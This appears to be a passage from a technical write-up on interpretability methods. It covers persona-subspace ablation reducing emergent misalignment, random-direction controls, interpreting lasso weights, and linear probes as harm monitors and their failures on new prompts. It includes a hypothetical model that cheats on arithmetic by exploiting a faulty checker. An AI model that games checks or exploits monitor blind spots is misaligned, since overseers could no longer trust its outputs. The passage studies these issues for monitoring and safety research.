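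Other methods provide some causal evidence about emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing an estimated persona subspace from a misaligned model's activations while the model answered reduced the misalignment rate from 27.9% to 17.7%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank gave a rate of 28.2%. To connect this to Zhang and colleagues' result, an analyst could remove such a subspace from the original model's activations and check whether the lasso's R² falls.

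### What removing a random direction tests

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compares the effects of removing meaningful and random directions. For 17 concepts in 29 base models, Henry removed the direction between the average activations of examples with and without the concept. This reduced the separation between the two groups at the final layer by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In all 472 combinations of concept and model included in the comparison, the concept direction had a larger effect than each of ten random ones. Henry left out another 21 combinations, mostly from two GPT-2 models, in which removing the concept direction did not reduce separation.

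Random directions should have a tiny effect, because a random unit vector has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction in a model of width d. For widths from 512 to 5,120, that is between 0.2% and 0.02%. The ratio of the concept direction's effect to the random direction's effect therefore grows with width even if the concept direction's effect stays the same, so Henry treats the ratio as descriptive only. The experiment rules out the possibility that removing any direction at all would destroy the separation. It measured separation inside the model, so it doesn't show that the concept directions control behaviour.

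Laubrock used stricter controls for steering. They included 50 random directions within the space of the top 20 principal components, where activations vary most, and 50 differences between the average activations for random halves of the texts. If a direction has more effect than these controls, high variance alone doesn't explain its effect.

In Zhang and colleagues' setup, projections that predict a behaviour need not cause it. Removing all 150 random directions from an activation would make every projection zero, leaving the lasso nothing to predict from. But the activation would keep about 97% of its squared length, so the model would probably behave much as before.

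### Why the fitted weights are hard to interpret

Random directions have no meaning of their own, so a large weight on the 17th direction in one draw is not evidence about the 17th direction in another.

With signed projections, an analyst can at least combine the weights into one vector in the original activation space, as in the earlier example with four coordinates. If R is the matrix of random directions and b is the list of fitted weights, the vector is

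w = Rᵀb

An analyst can compare this vector with other directions or use it for steering.

However, w also depends heavily on which random directions are drawn. The span of 150 random directions contains only 2.9% of a typical direction's squared length, so the cosine between w and a signal's true direction is at most about 0.17 (√0.029), an angle of at least 80°.

Suppose the score depends on one large component in the earlier example with 20 large components and 5,100 small ones. With unlimited data, the predictions from two independently drawn projections would have a correlation of 0.73, but the two weight vectors would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03. The weight vectors differ mostly along the small components, where even large differences barely change the predictions.

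Multiplying w by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a more stable vector. Each entry is the covariance between one coordinate and the prediction, so directions with little variance count for less. In the example, the vectors from two draws would have a cosine of about 0.99. The vector shows which activations vary with the prediction, but not whether they cause the behaviour.

Squared projections don't reduce to a single vector. Their prediction is a constant plus

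Σ bⱼ(a·gⱼ)² = aᵀQa, where Q = Rᵀ diag(b) R

Here gⱼ is the jth random direction, and diag(b) is the diagonal matrix of the weights. Q is a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix with rank at most the number of non-zero weights.

A case with two coordinates shows why no vector can replace it. Let the directions be (1, 1) and (1, −1), with weights of 1 and −1. The prediction is

(a₁ + a₂)² − (a₁ − a₂)² = 4a₁a₂

The activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 4, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give −4. If a linear prediction is the same for two opposite activations, it has to equal its constant term, and the constant term can't be both 4 and −4.

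An analyst can still extract the linear part of the prediction. Splitting each activation into the mean m and a deviation x, as before, gives

aᵀQa = mᵀQm + 2(Qm)·x + xᵀQx

The vector 2Qm describes how the prediction changes for small deviations from the mean. If the middle term accounts for most of the variance in the predictions, this vector summarizes the fit reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues' features may be close to that case, but checking would require the fitted weights and the mean activation.

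### When prediction is enough

For forecasting or monitoring, the cause may not matter. Suppose an analyst wants to find the questions on which a fine-tuned model is most harmful, but sampling and grading 50 answers to every question would cost too much. With an R² of 0.44, the correlation between predicted and actual scores is about 0.66. If both were normally distributed, a little over 40% of the questions in the worst tenth by prediction would also be in the worst tenth by actual score, compared with 10% of questions chosen at random.

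A simpler check may detect a behaviour just as well as a probe. Suppose a model learns to cheat on arithmetic problems by copying a wrong answer that is given in the prompt and that a faulty checker accepts. A probe might detect this almost perfectly, but comparing the model's answer with the prompt would too. Probes are more useful for behaviour that is hard to check from the text.

The predictions also have to work on new kinds of prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests, using a dataset whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. On held-out types of prompt from that dataset, the probes outperformed a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts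 that sounded harmful.

The same probes still worked well when Tsatsos applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models trained from the same base models. The direction separating harmful from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the original dataset changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A monitoring team could reuse such a probe after a model update, but would still need to test it on unfamiliar prompts.

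A probe's predictions can also reverse on new prompts. Laubrock's probes for AI authorship worked well on newspaper text, but on chat messages they tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, with a median d′ of about −0.5. Word-count classifiers trained on another set of news articles reversed in the same way, so the reversal came from the texts.

Zhang and colleagues tested each lasso on questions from the same set used to fit it. Their appendix lists three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with scores on both the general questions and the harmfulness benchmark, so an analyst could fit a lasso on one set and test it on the other without collecting more answers. The correlation would be more informative than R² because average scores can differ greatly between the sets. In related runs with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the averages were about 68 for the general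 questions and 22 for the benchmark. A lasso could rank the new questions well and still have a negative R² because its predictions were all too high or too low.
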